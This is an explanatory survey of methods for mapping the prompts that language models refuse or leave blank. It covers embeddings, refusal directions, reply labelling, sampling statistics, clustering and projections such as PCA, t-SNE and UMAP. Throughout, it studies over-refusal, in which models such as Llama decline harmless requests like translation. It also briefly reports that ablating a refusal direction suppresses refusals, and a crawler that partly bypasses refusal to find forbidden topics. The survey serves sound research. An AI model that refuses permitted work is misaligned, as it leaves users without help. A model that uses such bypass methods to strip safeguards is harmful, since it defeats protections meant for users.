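# Mapping where a language model refuses or returns nothing: methods and limits

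## Prompts as points and replies as labels

A refusal map plots prompts as points in an embedding space and labels each point with how a language model replied. Each text's position in this space is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or several thousand long. Researchers draw these maps to see whether the prompts a model refuses cluster, and what else those prompts have in common.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) maps about 300 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta publishes in full, so anyone can inspect its inner workings. Each prompt set one of five tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, translating it, rephrasing it, answering a question from supplied documents, or breaking a cipher. The text inside the task ranged from innocuous to plainly harmful. GPT-4o sorted the replies into answers and refusals. Llama answered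 157 prompts and refused 48 in which the task itself was legitimate. The printed total for refused harmful prompts is 75, but the rows above it add up to 104.

For each prompt, Maskey and colleagues took 4,096 numbers from inside Llama and reduced them to two for plotting. At the twelfth layer, the most visible structure is five clumps of points, one per task. The wrongly refused prompts lie within their own task's clump, among prompts that Llama answered, rather than with the refused harmful requests.

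No point on the map is labelled "empty", because GPT-4o's scheme had no class for a reply without text. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) recorded such replies when it put 718 conversations to 25 models three times each, with clinicians having written the part of a user in crisis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 652 of the conversations in all three runs, returned a blank in all three for 46, and returned a blank in only some runs for the remaining 20. *DistressBench* did not map these results, but a map of empty replies would need these three labels.

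### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it looks up a stored vector (a list of numbers) called the token embedding. At this stage, "kill" has the same vector in a question about murder as in a question about how to kill the lights.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds two corrections to the vector it receives. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms the information at that one position. The running total at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state, or activation. As *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains, attention in these models uses only the current and earlier tokens, so a hidden state can't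 carry information about later ones. To begin its reply, perhaps with "Sorry", the model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

A prompt has one hidden state per token per layer, so a 14-token question in a 32-layer model has 448, and whoever draws the map has to pick one or use some average. The choice of token can determine whether the map shows harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues found this in three open chat models, which wrap the user's text in a template ending with a few fixed tokens that signal the start of the reply. They compared the last token of the user's text with the last token of the template, looking at harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the user's text, the answered harmful requests mostly clustered with other harmful requests. At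 the end of the template, they clustered with other answered requests, and the refused harmless requests clustered with other refused ones, though in Llama 2 this switch appeared only in the later layers.

The separation between groups also depends on the layer. Maskey and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score, which runs from -1 to +1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The score peaked at 0.45 in layer 12 when they grouped prompts by task, but at only 0.17, in a later layer, when they grouped the prompts within each task by whether Llama had refused. Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing a layer. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, used the top layer, reasoning that it should contain all the information about the coming reply. *Refusal Direction is Universal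 Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) instead compares candidates by how much intervening on each one changes the model's refusals.

### Three spaces for the same prompts

Token embeddings take the least computation to map. A prompt is a sequence of them, usually averaged into a single point. Averaging loses word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" land on the same point. Such a map can show how far wording alone separates the prompts, before the model has computed anything. Sometimes wording is enough to separate most of them. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a label off the vectors) identified the task of Maskey and colleagues' prompts with 80% accuracy at the first layer, which they attributed to the fixed phrases used to word each task.

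A text-encoder embedding comes from a separate model that turns a whole text into one vector, with similar meanings close together. *IssueBench* (2025), a benchmark for bias in writing assistance, used such embeddings to group prompts, with no refusals involved. A public encoder turned each prompt into 768 numbers, a second program reduced these to 20, and a clustering method sorted 19,661 prompts into 396 clusters. The method left out the other 39% because they fitted no cluster. The points don't depend on the replies, so giving the same prompts to two different chat models would change only the labels.

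A text-encoder map therefore describes the prompts as another model encodes them. It can still show which topics or phrasings tend to draw refusals, and it may be the only map available for a model that outsiders reach only through a paid interface. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained the encoder BERT to predict from a question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it, and got 76% right on 985 questions that they had labelled by hand. But the compliance rates they report imply that ChatGPT answered roughly 69% of those questions, so always guessing "answered" would have scored only about seven points lower. ChatGPT as they tested it is also much older than the systems now in use, and the figure may not carry over.

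Only hidden states show what the model under study computes from a prompt. Token embeddings belong to the same model, but a token's embedding is the same whatever the rest of the prompt says. A researcher can also alter hidden states while the model is running to see whether the reply changes. But a hidden state is a sum that starts from the token embedding, and it retains information about the prompt's wording. Maskey and colleagues, for example, found that a probe could tell their two sorts of refusal apart at every layer, including the first, seemingly without error. They warn that it may have detected only differences between the datasets the texts came from.

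### What the marks stand for

A null response is a reply that gives the user none of what they asked for. Null responses include refusals, where the model declines in words, and empty replies, which contain no visible text. An empty reply counts whatever its cause, which could be a filter outside the model. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. Whether a request is harmless can be a matter of judgment. For example, Maskey and colleagues count it as an over-refusal when Llama declines to translate a dangerous question into French, because they consider translation a benign task.

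Real replies do not divide neatly into two classes. Reuter and Schulze started with two and had eight after reading more than 2,000 replies. Of the 646 replies they counted as refusals, 346 were outright rejections. In 215, ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question, and in 61 it contradicted something the question took for granted. In another 21 it disavowed the answer and then gave it, so those replies are not null responses under the definition above. Nearly half the "refused" points on a map of this data would be open to dispute.

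A model may also refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each question and coloured each point by the share that were refusals, which seems better than a single yes-or-no label.

Zhao and colleagues, like many others, label a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". An empty reply contains no such phrase, so it counts as an answer under this rule. Maps labelled this way would therefore show no empty replies, even if there were some.

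### Distance, direction and boundary

Whether prompts lie close together depends on the measure, and the two common ones, straight-line distance and cosine similarity, can disagree. For example, if A is at (1, 1), B at (3, 3) and C at (3, 1) on graph paper, C is 2 units from A and B is about 2.8 units from A, so A's nearest neighbour by distance is C. Cosine similarity ignores how far the points are from the origin and compares only their directions from it. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and -1 for opposite directions. A and B are in the same direction from the origin and score 1, while A and C score about 0.89, so A's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity is B.

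Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is. If the origin moves to (2, 1), halfway between A and C, those two points lie in opposite directions from it and their cosine similarity is -1, though they are still 2 units apart.

Suppose the model answered A and C and refused B. The centroid of a group is its average position, which for the answered prompts is (2, 1). The refusal direction is the arrow from the centroid of the answered prompts to that of the refused ones, here one step right and two steps up. Some researchers use other methods to fit an arrow for the same purpose. A boundary is a line (in more dimensions, a surface) that separates refused prompts from answered ones. A region is a part of the space where prompts get the same kind of response.

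Cosine similarity can also compare two directions, and much of the dispute over refusal depends on such comparisons. The values need a reference scale. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.1 between the refusal direction and a direction for harmfulness. They call this low because, among new prompts, those the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those it answered averaged -0.14.

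The same set of prompts can be divided by more than one boundary. Zheng and colleagues wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions in pairs that share a verb, with nearly equal average lengths, so that format could not separate the two groups. They fitted one boundary to the questions' harmfulness and another to the models' refusals. With most prompt sets, these two boundaries are hard to tell apart because nearly all the refused prompts are harmful and nearly all the answered ones are harmless. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, therefore test on four pools of equal size: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, benign and refused, and benign and answered. Comparing only the benign-and-answered pool with the harmful-and-refused pool would give a direction that could represent harm, refusal or both.

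### Three views and three questions

According to the single-direction view, refused prompts differ from answered ones along one direction in the model's hidden states, whatever their subject. The view comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which showed that removing this direction from chat models' hidden states suppressed their refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

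On the several-regions view, there are different kinds of refusal, each with its own place or direction, and a single direction averages over them. In support, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, that control refusal, and Joad and colleagues found clearly different directions for eleven categories of refusal.

On the prompt-property view, the map mostly reflects the prompts' topic, format and source, and refusals look clustered because refused prompts share those features. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that, in the hidden states of three models, malicious prompts clustered together with cleaned versions that had the same structure but harmless content.

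Each of these views can be partly true, but they differ on three questions. The first is how much structure would appear by chance. About 300 points in 4,096 dimensions are so sparse that a flat boundary can almost always separate them perfectly, even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. Clean separation of the prompts used to fit a boundary is therefore not evidence for any of the views, and a test needs held-out data, meaning prompts not used in the fitting.

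It is also unclear whether separate regions mean separate mechanisms. The eleven directions of Joad and colleagues typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, yet adding any of them to the hidden states raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, which favours a single mechanism. But when they removed the direction for safety refusals, models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests in categories such as missing information or missing abilities, which suggests more than one. Geometry alone cannot settle the question, because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that two directions at right angles can still affect each other under intervention.

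Empty replies may not form a region in the model's hidden states. In the DistressBench conversations, Fable 5 returned them far more often on some topics than on others, so a text-encoder map might well show them clustered. But if a filter in front of the model produced them, the clusters would reflect the filter's behavior rather than the model's hidden states.

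## Finding prompts that reliably draw a refusal or an empty reply

To map a region of null responses, a researcher first needs prompts that consistently produce them. To find these, the researcher chooses a pool of prompts, runs each one several times, labels the replies, groups the prompts, and computes the share of null responses in each group.

### Choosing a pool and running it

Most prompt pools come from existing collections of harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) merged two such collections into a set of 876 prompts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 prompts, 132 from a refusal benchmark and 68 from real chatbot conversations.

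Researchers can also start from outside knowledge of what a model might avoid. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to comment on each. Twelve topics drew a null response. DeepSeek's interface blocked four with an error message and returned an empty string for the other eight. None of the 20 comparison topics drew a null response, but 20 is too few to show a difference, because even at the same rate of 1.9%, a set of that size would contain no null response about 69% of the time.

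Repeated runs matter because language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen ran every prompt 20 times on each of four small open models, with the runs split across four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts changed label at least once between refused, partly answered and answered. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label from a single run matched the majority label of the 20 runs in 92.5% of cases. Replies can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, probably because of rounding in the hardware. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five temperature-zero runs for only 17.6% of prompts.

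*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calculates each prompt's refusal probability without sampling, by adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed list of refusal phrases. This works only with access to those probabilities, and it misses refusals that use other wording.

### What "reliably" means

Suppose a prompt draws a null response in 30 runs out of 30. Call the probability that the model answers on any one run the failure rate, *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance of 30 null responses in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

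*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If a prompt draws a refusal or an empty reply in all 30 runs, the model may still answer it up to 9.5% of the time, at 95% confidence.

Claude Fable 5 returned a blank in all three DistressBench runs for 46 conversations, but after only three runs, any single conversation could still draw a non-blank reply up to 63% of the time (the 95% upper confidence limit). Five blanks in five runs lower that limit to 45%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 runs that all return blanks.

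The calculation also assumes that the researcher picked the prompt before seeing its results. If 1,000 candidate prompts each had a 90% chance of drawing a refusal or an empty reply on any run, about 42 of them would still score 30 out of 30 by luck. A prompt that passes such a screening should be tested again with new runs at the temperature used in practice, since 30 near-copies of one reply at temperature zero carry little more information than one.

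### Why the label must come from the reply

A model may answer a prompt that a dataset tags as "harmful", because the tag describes only the request. Across 16 models, Li and colleagues found that 17% of replies to their harmful prompts complied fully and another 4% complied partly. The combined share ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for a version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering. A map that used the tag to label refusals would therefore mislabel about a fifth of these replies, in which the model at least partly answered.

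Harmful prompts that a model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses are usually the hardest to find. Joad and colleagues sorted prompts into four pools by whether they were tagged harmful or harmless and whether the model refused or answered them. To do this, they first ran the unmodified model and used a classifier called WildGuard to label its replies. But they computed their eleven refusal directions from prompts that the source datasets had marked for refusal, so those directions may partly reflect what the datasets' makers thought a model should refuse.

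A prompt that the model refuses in 12 of 20 runs doesn't fit cleanly in any of the four pools. The researcher can label it by the majority outcome or, as Zheng and colleagues did, use the refusal rate as the label.

### Phrase lists, classifiers and judges

The easiest way to label replies is to search for stock phrases, as Zhao and colleagues did. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested a phrase list of this kind on 50 human-labelled replies. The list flagged no answers as refusals, but it caught only 36% of the refusals. A safety classifier built on a Llama model caught 84% of the refusals and correctly labelled 88% of the answers. Fifty replies is a small sample, but the gap in refusals caught is wide.

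Phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that this had fallen to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. A list built around apologies would now miss nearly all refusals from those companies' models. A list of phrases that decline outright would do better, since 90% of the refusals in the study were still explicit.

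*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies about 72% of the replies with a list built from each model's most frequent refusals, and uses a language model to judge the rest.

Judges handle unfamiliar wording better. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort replies into full, partial and no compliance, it agreed with human labels on 95 of 100, though it refused to classify 0.5% of the full set. Two judges can often agree by chance when most replies are of one kind. Larsen's judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same label to 89.1% of about 35,000 replies. But most of those replies were refusals, so labels assigned at random in the same proportions would have matched about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

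Some apparent changes in a model's behavior come from the judge. For each of 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 produced five identical replies at temperature zero, but Haiku, the judge, labeled the replies inconsistently for nine of those prompts.

Studies also disagree about what counts as a refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) counts a disclaimer followed by an answer as answered, while Reuter and Schulze count it as refused. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) doesn't count a lecture or redirection as a refusal unless it includes an explicit "no", whereas Larsen's judges counted safety-focused redirection as refusal. The choice can change results a lot. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals. GPT-5.2 was right 88.9% of the time when partial refusals counted as refusals, and 56.8% when only full ones did.

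Studies often don't record empty replies separately at this stage. The judge in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) has instructions to treat empty or garbled output as a refusal. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, also count a missing reply as a refusal. Li and colleagues instead set aside the 2% of cases in which a filter blocked the request. Each rule may suit its own study, but none gives empty replies their own category on a map. It would be easy to check each reply for visible text before judging it, and to record any error code.

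Phrase lists and checks for blank text both miss answers about something else. Besides its 12 null responses, DeepSeek-R1 gave 72 answers that contained none of the topic's keywords. Pan and Xu describe a Chinese model that, when asked about the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, called him a Japanese scientist. Such a reply gives the user nothing they asked for, but most labelling schemes would mark it as answered.

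### Grouping the prompts

After labeling, the researcher groups prompts by position, usually with k-means or HDBSCAN. Seven prompts on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 and 20, show how the two methods differ.

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, K, and K starting centroids. Each point joins its nearest centroid, each centroid moves to the average of its points, and the two steps repeat until nothing changes. The result can depend on the starting centroids. For the points 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 and 20 with K = 2, starting from 0 and 10 gives {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10, 20}, while starting from 2 and 20 gives {0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10} and {20}. Researchers therefore usually try many starts and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance between points and centroids. Here that is the first result, with a total of 94.75 against 100. They can't choose K the same way, because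 the smallest achievable total keeps falling as K rises, reaching zero when every prompt has its own cluster. K-means works best when clusters are round and similar in spread, and it puts every prompt into a cluster, however unusual the prompt is.

HDBSCAN looks for areas where points lie more densely than around them. The name, as Berba (2020), in *Understanding Density-based Clustering*, explains, stands for "Hierarchical Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise". The method has five steps:

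1. Find each point's core distance, meaning the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. With *k* = 2, this is 1 for the points at 1 and 9, 2 for those at 0, 2, 8 and 10, and 11 for the one at 20.
2. Replace the distance between two points with the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. This pushes isolated points further away.
3. Join all the points with the set of links that has the smallest total length. Here the links, from left to right, have lengths 2, 2, 6, 2, 2 and 11.
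4. Cut the links from longest to shortest, and ignore any piece below a minimum cluster size, say 3. The first cut strands the point at 20, which becomes noise. The second leaves {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10}. Cutting the links of length 2 dissolves both.
5. Keep the clusters that last longest as the cutting goes on. For each point in a cluster, take 1 divided by the link length at which the point drops out, subtract 1 divided by the length at which the cluster appeared, and add up the results. Each group of three scores 3 × (1/2 − 1/6) = 1. The whole set scores about 1.1, less than the two groups' combined 2, so the method keeps the two groups.

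The last step applies a rule called "excess of mass", which the *API Reference* for hdbscan, a widely used program, lists as the default. The number of clusters depends on the settings, though the researcher doesn't choose it directly. With a minimum size of 4 instead of 3, neither group of three qualifies, and under its default settings the program would label all seven prompts as noise. Raising *k* also tends to turn more of the sparse points into noise. Noise can make up a large share of real data, as in IssueBench, where 39% of prompts fitted no cluster. Null-response prompts labelled as noise belong to no group, so they aren't counted in the group rates.

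The last step of the search is to average the prompts' null-response rates within each group. A group at 50% might consist of prompts that the model refuses half the time, or of equal numbers of prompts that it always refuses and never refuses. Even prompts with similar meanings can have very different refusal rates. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, the model Gemma-7b refused 28.73% of requests when told to answer as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person", though a text encoder would probably place these prompts close together. A group's rate should therefore be reported with the spread between prompts and the number of prompts. Larsen found no unstable prompts about self-harm, but the group had only 15 prompts, so by the calculation above the true share of unstable prompts could be as high as 18%.

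### Crawling for topics

A fixed pool of prompts contains only what someone thought to include. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that extends its own pool. Starting from a generic seed term, the crawler gets the model to list related topics it might refuse, using a technique that partly bypasses the refusal. The crawler discards terms whose text-encoder embeddings nearly match that of a term it already has. For each remaining term, the model under study writes six requests for help and then responds to them. If the model refuses at least half of them, the crawler records the term as refused and uses it as a new seed.

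Three refusals out of six are compatible with a true rate between about 12 and 88%, so the crawl is better at finding candidates than at measuring how often the model refuses them. Rager and colleagues also put each term into the same stock question, so they missed refusals that depend on how a request is written, such as refusals of incomplete requests.

The crawler was tested on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose public safety training data covers 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the counts in the paper's table add up to 30. Asking the model directly what it refuses found 28 with fewer prompts, so the crawler offered little advantage on this test.

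The evidence for crawling comes from DeepSeek-R1-70B, where the crawl found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions had not revealed. Rager and colleagues also crawled Llama-3.3-70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 and R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that Perplexity had retrained to remove political censorship. The models refused mostly the same topics related to illegal activity but differed strongly on politics. A compressed copy of R1-1776 refused ten groups of topics that the uncompressed original answered. Perplexity had tested the original but was serving the compressed copy to customers, a mismatch it has since fixed. A refusal map therefore holds only for the exact version of the model that produced the replies.

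Crawling needs a kind of access that most commercial interfaces, including OpenAI's, don't offer. And since each new term comes from an earlier one, the crawler could miss a refused topic that the model doesn't associate with any of the others.

### Predicting refusal from the prompt

If the text of a prompt were enough to predict a refusal, researchers could screen a huge pool of prompts and run only those likely to be refused. Reuter and Schulze made an early attempt with a BERT classifier. To get enough training data, they used another classifier, which was 96.5% accurate at recognising refusals, to label ChatGPT's replies to 10,000 Quora questions. BERT then did only two points better than a simple model based on words and short phrases. The simple model had mostly learned which subjects were touchy, and its strongest signs of refusal included "trump", "stupid" and plural names for groups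 of people.

Larsen's more recent attempt predicts which prompts will change label between runs. It uses only eight surface features, such as word count and the number of sensitive terms. Given one unstable and one stable prompt, it identifies the unstable one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gondil asked each model to predict whether it would refuse a request, then gave it the same request in a new conversation. Accuracy was 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Always predicting an answer would score about 74%, since an estimated 26% of requests drew a refusal. This estimate uses the refusal rates that Gondil gives for the middle levels of harm and assumes that the models answered the safe requests and refused the plainly harmful ones. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% for requests that a model sometimes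 refused and sometimes answered, so the predictions are weakest near the refusal boundary, where they would be most useful for mapping.

Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60%, and concludes that models are rarely undecided. But each rate is based on only three replies, one to the original request and one to each of two paraphrases. The only possible rates are therefore 0, 33, 67 and 100%, so the gap between 40 and 60% results from the study's design.

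### What the pool leaves out

A map can show refusals only for the kinds of prompts someone has tried. If one kind of request makes up one in a thousand of users' requests, a random sample of 300 will contain none of that kind 74% of the time. Most pools of prompts aren't random samples. Reuter and Schulze noticed that many of their offensive Quora questions were about caste, region and religion in India, and doubted that these matched what OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid. A map of that pool would cover Indian politics in detail but might contain nothing on subjects that ChatGPT refused more often.

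The choice of prompts and the labelling rule can together change the rate reported for a single developer's models. Pan and Xu asked a DeepSeek model 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations, and report that it refused about 36%. Qiu and colleagues found 12 null responses and 72 off-topic answers, which together make up 13% of their topics. Those topics included subjects such as technology and the environment, where they found no suppression.

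A map of one model's refusals can't be used to fill gaps in another model's map. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* compared three models that refused a significant number of its prompts. All three refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing persona than as a left-wing one, but other features of the prompts often affected their refusals differently.

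If an area of a refusal map shows no refusals or empty replies, the model may answer everything there, or nobody may have tested it. In an untested area, the model might refuse harmless requests, return empty replies, or answer requests its developers meant it to decline.

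## Describing a region by projection, centroid and boundary

Once the prompts have labels, a researcher can plot them in two dimensions, compare the average positions of the refused and answered prompts, or fit a boundary between them. Each method discards some information about the prompts, so two methods can describe the same set differently.

For example, suppose a model's hidden states each contained two numbers instead of thousands. Suppose also that the model refused four prompts, with hidden states at (4, 1), (5, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 3), and answered four others, with hidden states at (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 2).

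### The centroid difference

The refused prompts have their centroid at (4.5, 2) and the answered prompts at (1.5, 1). The refusal direction is the difference:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered) = (4.5, 2) − (1.5, 1) = (3, 1).

Projecting a prompt on r means multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate of r and adding the results. A prompt at (x, y) scores 3x + y, so the one at (4, 1) scores 13. Dividing the score by the length of r (√10, or about 3.16) gives a distance along the arrow. The refused prompts score between 13 and 18, and the answered ones between 3 and 8.

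The point halfway between the centroids, (3, 1.5), scores 10.5, so the midpoint boundary is the line 3x + y = 10.5. Prompts that score above 10.5 are predicted to be refused, and those below it to be answered. Every point on this line is equally far from the two centroids, so the boundary gives the same predictions as the nearest-centroid rule, which assigns a prompt to the group whose centroid is closer. The rule works best when both groups are round and similar in spread.

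Suppose the researcher finds two more refused prompts, at (0, 6) and (1, 6). They score 6 and 9, so the boundary misclassifies them as answered. Including them moves the refused centroid to about (3.17, 3.33) and changes r to about (1.67, 2.33). Multiplying r by 3 gives the whole numbers (5, 7), and the new midpoint boundary is 5x + 7y ≈ 26.8.

| Prompt | Reply | 3x + y (boundary 10.5) | 5x + 7y (boundary 26.8) |
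|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | refused | 13 | 27 |
| (5, 1) | refused | 16 | 32 |
| (4, 3) | refused | 15 | 41 |
| (5, 3) | refused | 18 | 46 |
| (1, 0) | answered | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | answered | 6 | 10 |
| (1, 2) | answered | 5 | 19 |
| (2, 2) | answered | 8 | 24 |
| (0, 6) | refused, added later | 6 | 42 |
| (1, 6) | refused, added later | 9 | 47 |

The new boundary separates all ten prompts, though (4, 1) is barely on the correct side. But the direction has turned by about 36 degrees even though the model hasn't changed. The direction depends on which refusals the researcher happened to sample. A simple check is to split the refused prompts into random halves, compute r from each half, and measure the angle between the two directions. This wouldn't reveal a kind of refusal that is missing from the whole pool, such as the two at the top of this map before anyone found them.

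Published directions also differ in which prompts go into the averages. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* subtracts the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, classifying them by dataset label rather than by the model's replies. Maskey and colleagues subtract the average for harmless prompts that the model answered from the average for harmful prompts that it refused. Both directions therefore mix harmfulness with refusal. To study over-refusal, Maskey and colleagues compute another direction from harmless prompts alone, contrasting those the model refused with those it answered, which keeps harmfulness roughly constant.

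### Principal component analysis

Real hidden states have too many dimensions to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and a PCA map usually shows the first two. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) explains that no other flat picture has a smaller total squared distance between the original points and their plotted positions.

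We find the components by first subtracting the average position from every point. For the eight original prompts, the squared deviations add up to 20 in x and 10 in y, and the products of the x and y deviations add up to 6. The components are the eigenvectors of the matrix with rows (20, 6) and (6, 10), which are the directions the matrix stretches without turning. The amounts of stretch, or eigenvalues, are about 22.8 and 7.2.

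The explained variance of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Here the first component explains 22.8 / 30, or 76%, and lies 7 degrees from r. PCA nearly recovered the refusal direction without using the labels, because the gap between refused and answered prompts happened to be the largest source of variation in the data.

With the two extra prompts, the first component of all ten points explains 68% of the variance but lies about 67 degrees from the new r. Along this component, the four original refused prompts overlap with the answered ones, and only the two new prompts stand apart. A plot of the first component alone would suggest that most refused prompts don't differ from answered ones, although a straight line separates the two groups perfectly.

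PCA preserves broad differences and discards any that lie in the components not plotted. Jolliffe and Cadima describe 70% of the variance as a common but subjective cut-off. In their example of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, two components keep over 95%, and the first is easy to interpret as overall size. A PCA map should state the percentage of variance it keeps, because a map that keeps 20% may hide the difference of interest. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the same map can come out mirrored in another program.

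Explained variance can also describe the shape of a single group. Maskey and colleagues counted the components needed to explain 80% of the variance and found that over-refusals needed more than refusals of harmful requests did. The count can't exceed the number of prompts minus one, so a small group can look simpler than it is. This limit doesn't explain their result, because the over-refusals were the smaller group.

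### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA projects data onto straight axes. If the points lie on a curved surface, such as a rolled-up sheet, this flat projection can put points from different layers on top of each other. t-SNE and UMAP are instead designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it on the map.

t-SNE is short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced. It has three steps:

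1. Turn the distances from each point to all the others into probabilities that add up to 1. A point at distance *d* gets a probability proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), so near neighbours get most of it. The program sets σ separately for each point to match a chosen perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count, typically between 5 and 50. The two probabilities for each pair of points are then averaged and rescaled to give one value, *p*.
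2. Place the points on a flat map, usually at random, and compute a similar value, *q*, for each pair. This time it is proportional to 1/(1 + *D*²), where *D* is the distance on the map.
3. Move the points step by step to reduce the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all pairs.

The sum penalises some errors much more than others. If a pair of close neighbours has *p* = 0.1 but the map gives it *q* = 0.01, the pair adds about 0.23 to the sum. If a distant pair has *p* = 0.01 but *q* = 0.1, its own term is slightly negative, about −0.02. That error is penalised only indirectly, because all the *q* values must add up to 1 and a larger *q* for one pair leaves less for the others. t-SNE therefore gives much more weight to keeping neighbours together than to keeping distant points apart.

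The formula in step 2 lets moderately distant points sit further apart on the map than they really are. A flat map needs this extra room because it can't reproduce the distances of a space with many dimensions. In ten dimensions, for example, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a flat map only three can.

UMAP, or uniform manifold approximation and projection, starts from a network of neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe how it links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight of

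exp(−(*d* − ρ)/σ),

where *d* is the distance to the neighbour and ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour of all. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, and the program sets σ so that each point's weights add up to log₂ *k*. It then merges the weights from the two ends of each link. To draw the map, it pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen other points away.

This weighting discards absolute distance. With *k* = 3 in the example, the link from the refused prompt at (0, 6) to the answered prompt at (1, 2) has a weight of 0.31. The link from the answered prompt at (1, 0) to (1, 2) has almost the same weight, 0.33, although it is less than half as long.

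The settings also affect the map. McInnes and colleagues explain that a small *k* preserves fine detail but tends to break the map into pieces, while a large *k* shows the broad shape but blurs the detail. They regard min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack together, as essentially aesthetic. Some of the empty space around a cluster of refusals may come from these settings.

The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no meaning, and both methods can produce clusters and gaps that misrepresent the original space. t-SNE can also give a different map from each new random start. McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 samples, because UMAP's shortcuts for speed can then give poor maps. Many refusal maps use fewer samples than that, including Zheng and colleagues' PCA map of 200 questions.

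The original t-SNE also has no rule for placing a new prompt on a finished map, so a researcher can't use it to test a region on held-out prompts. Testing a prompt with r takes one multiplication per coordinate. A t-SNE or UMAP map can help a researcher choose which prompts to look at together, but any claim about distance, direction or boundary needs a measurement in the original space. Maskey and colleagues, for example, compute their silhouette scores from all 4,096 numbers and use PCA only for the plots.

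### Measuring how well the groups separate

The silhouette score compares *a*, a point's average distance to the other points in its own group, with *b*, its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. With the original eight prompts, the refused prompt at (4, 1) has an *a* of 1.75 and a *b* of 2.70, so its score is 0.35. The average over all eight prompts is 0.48.

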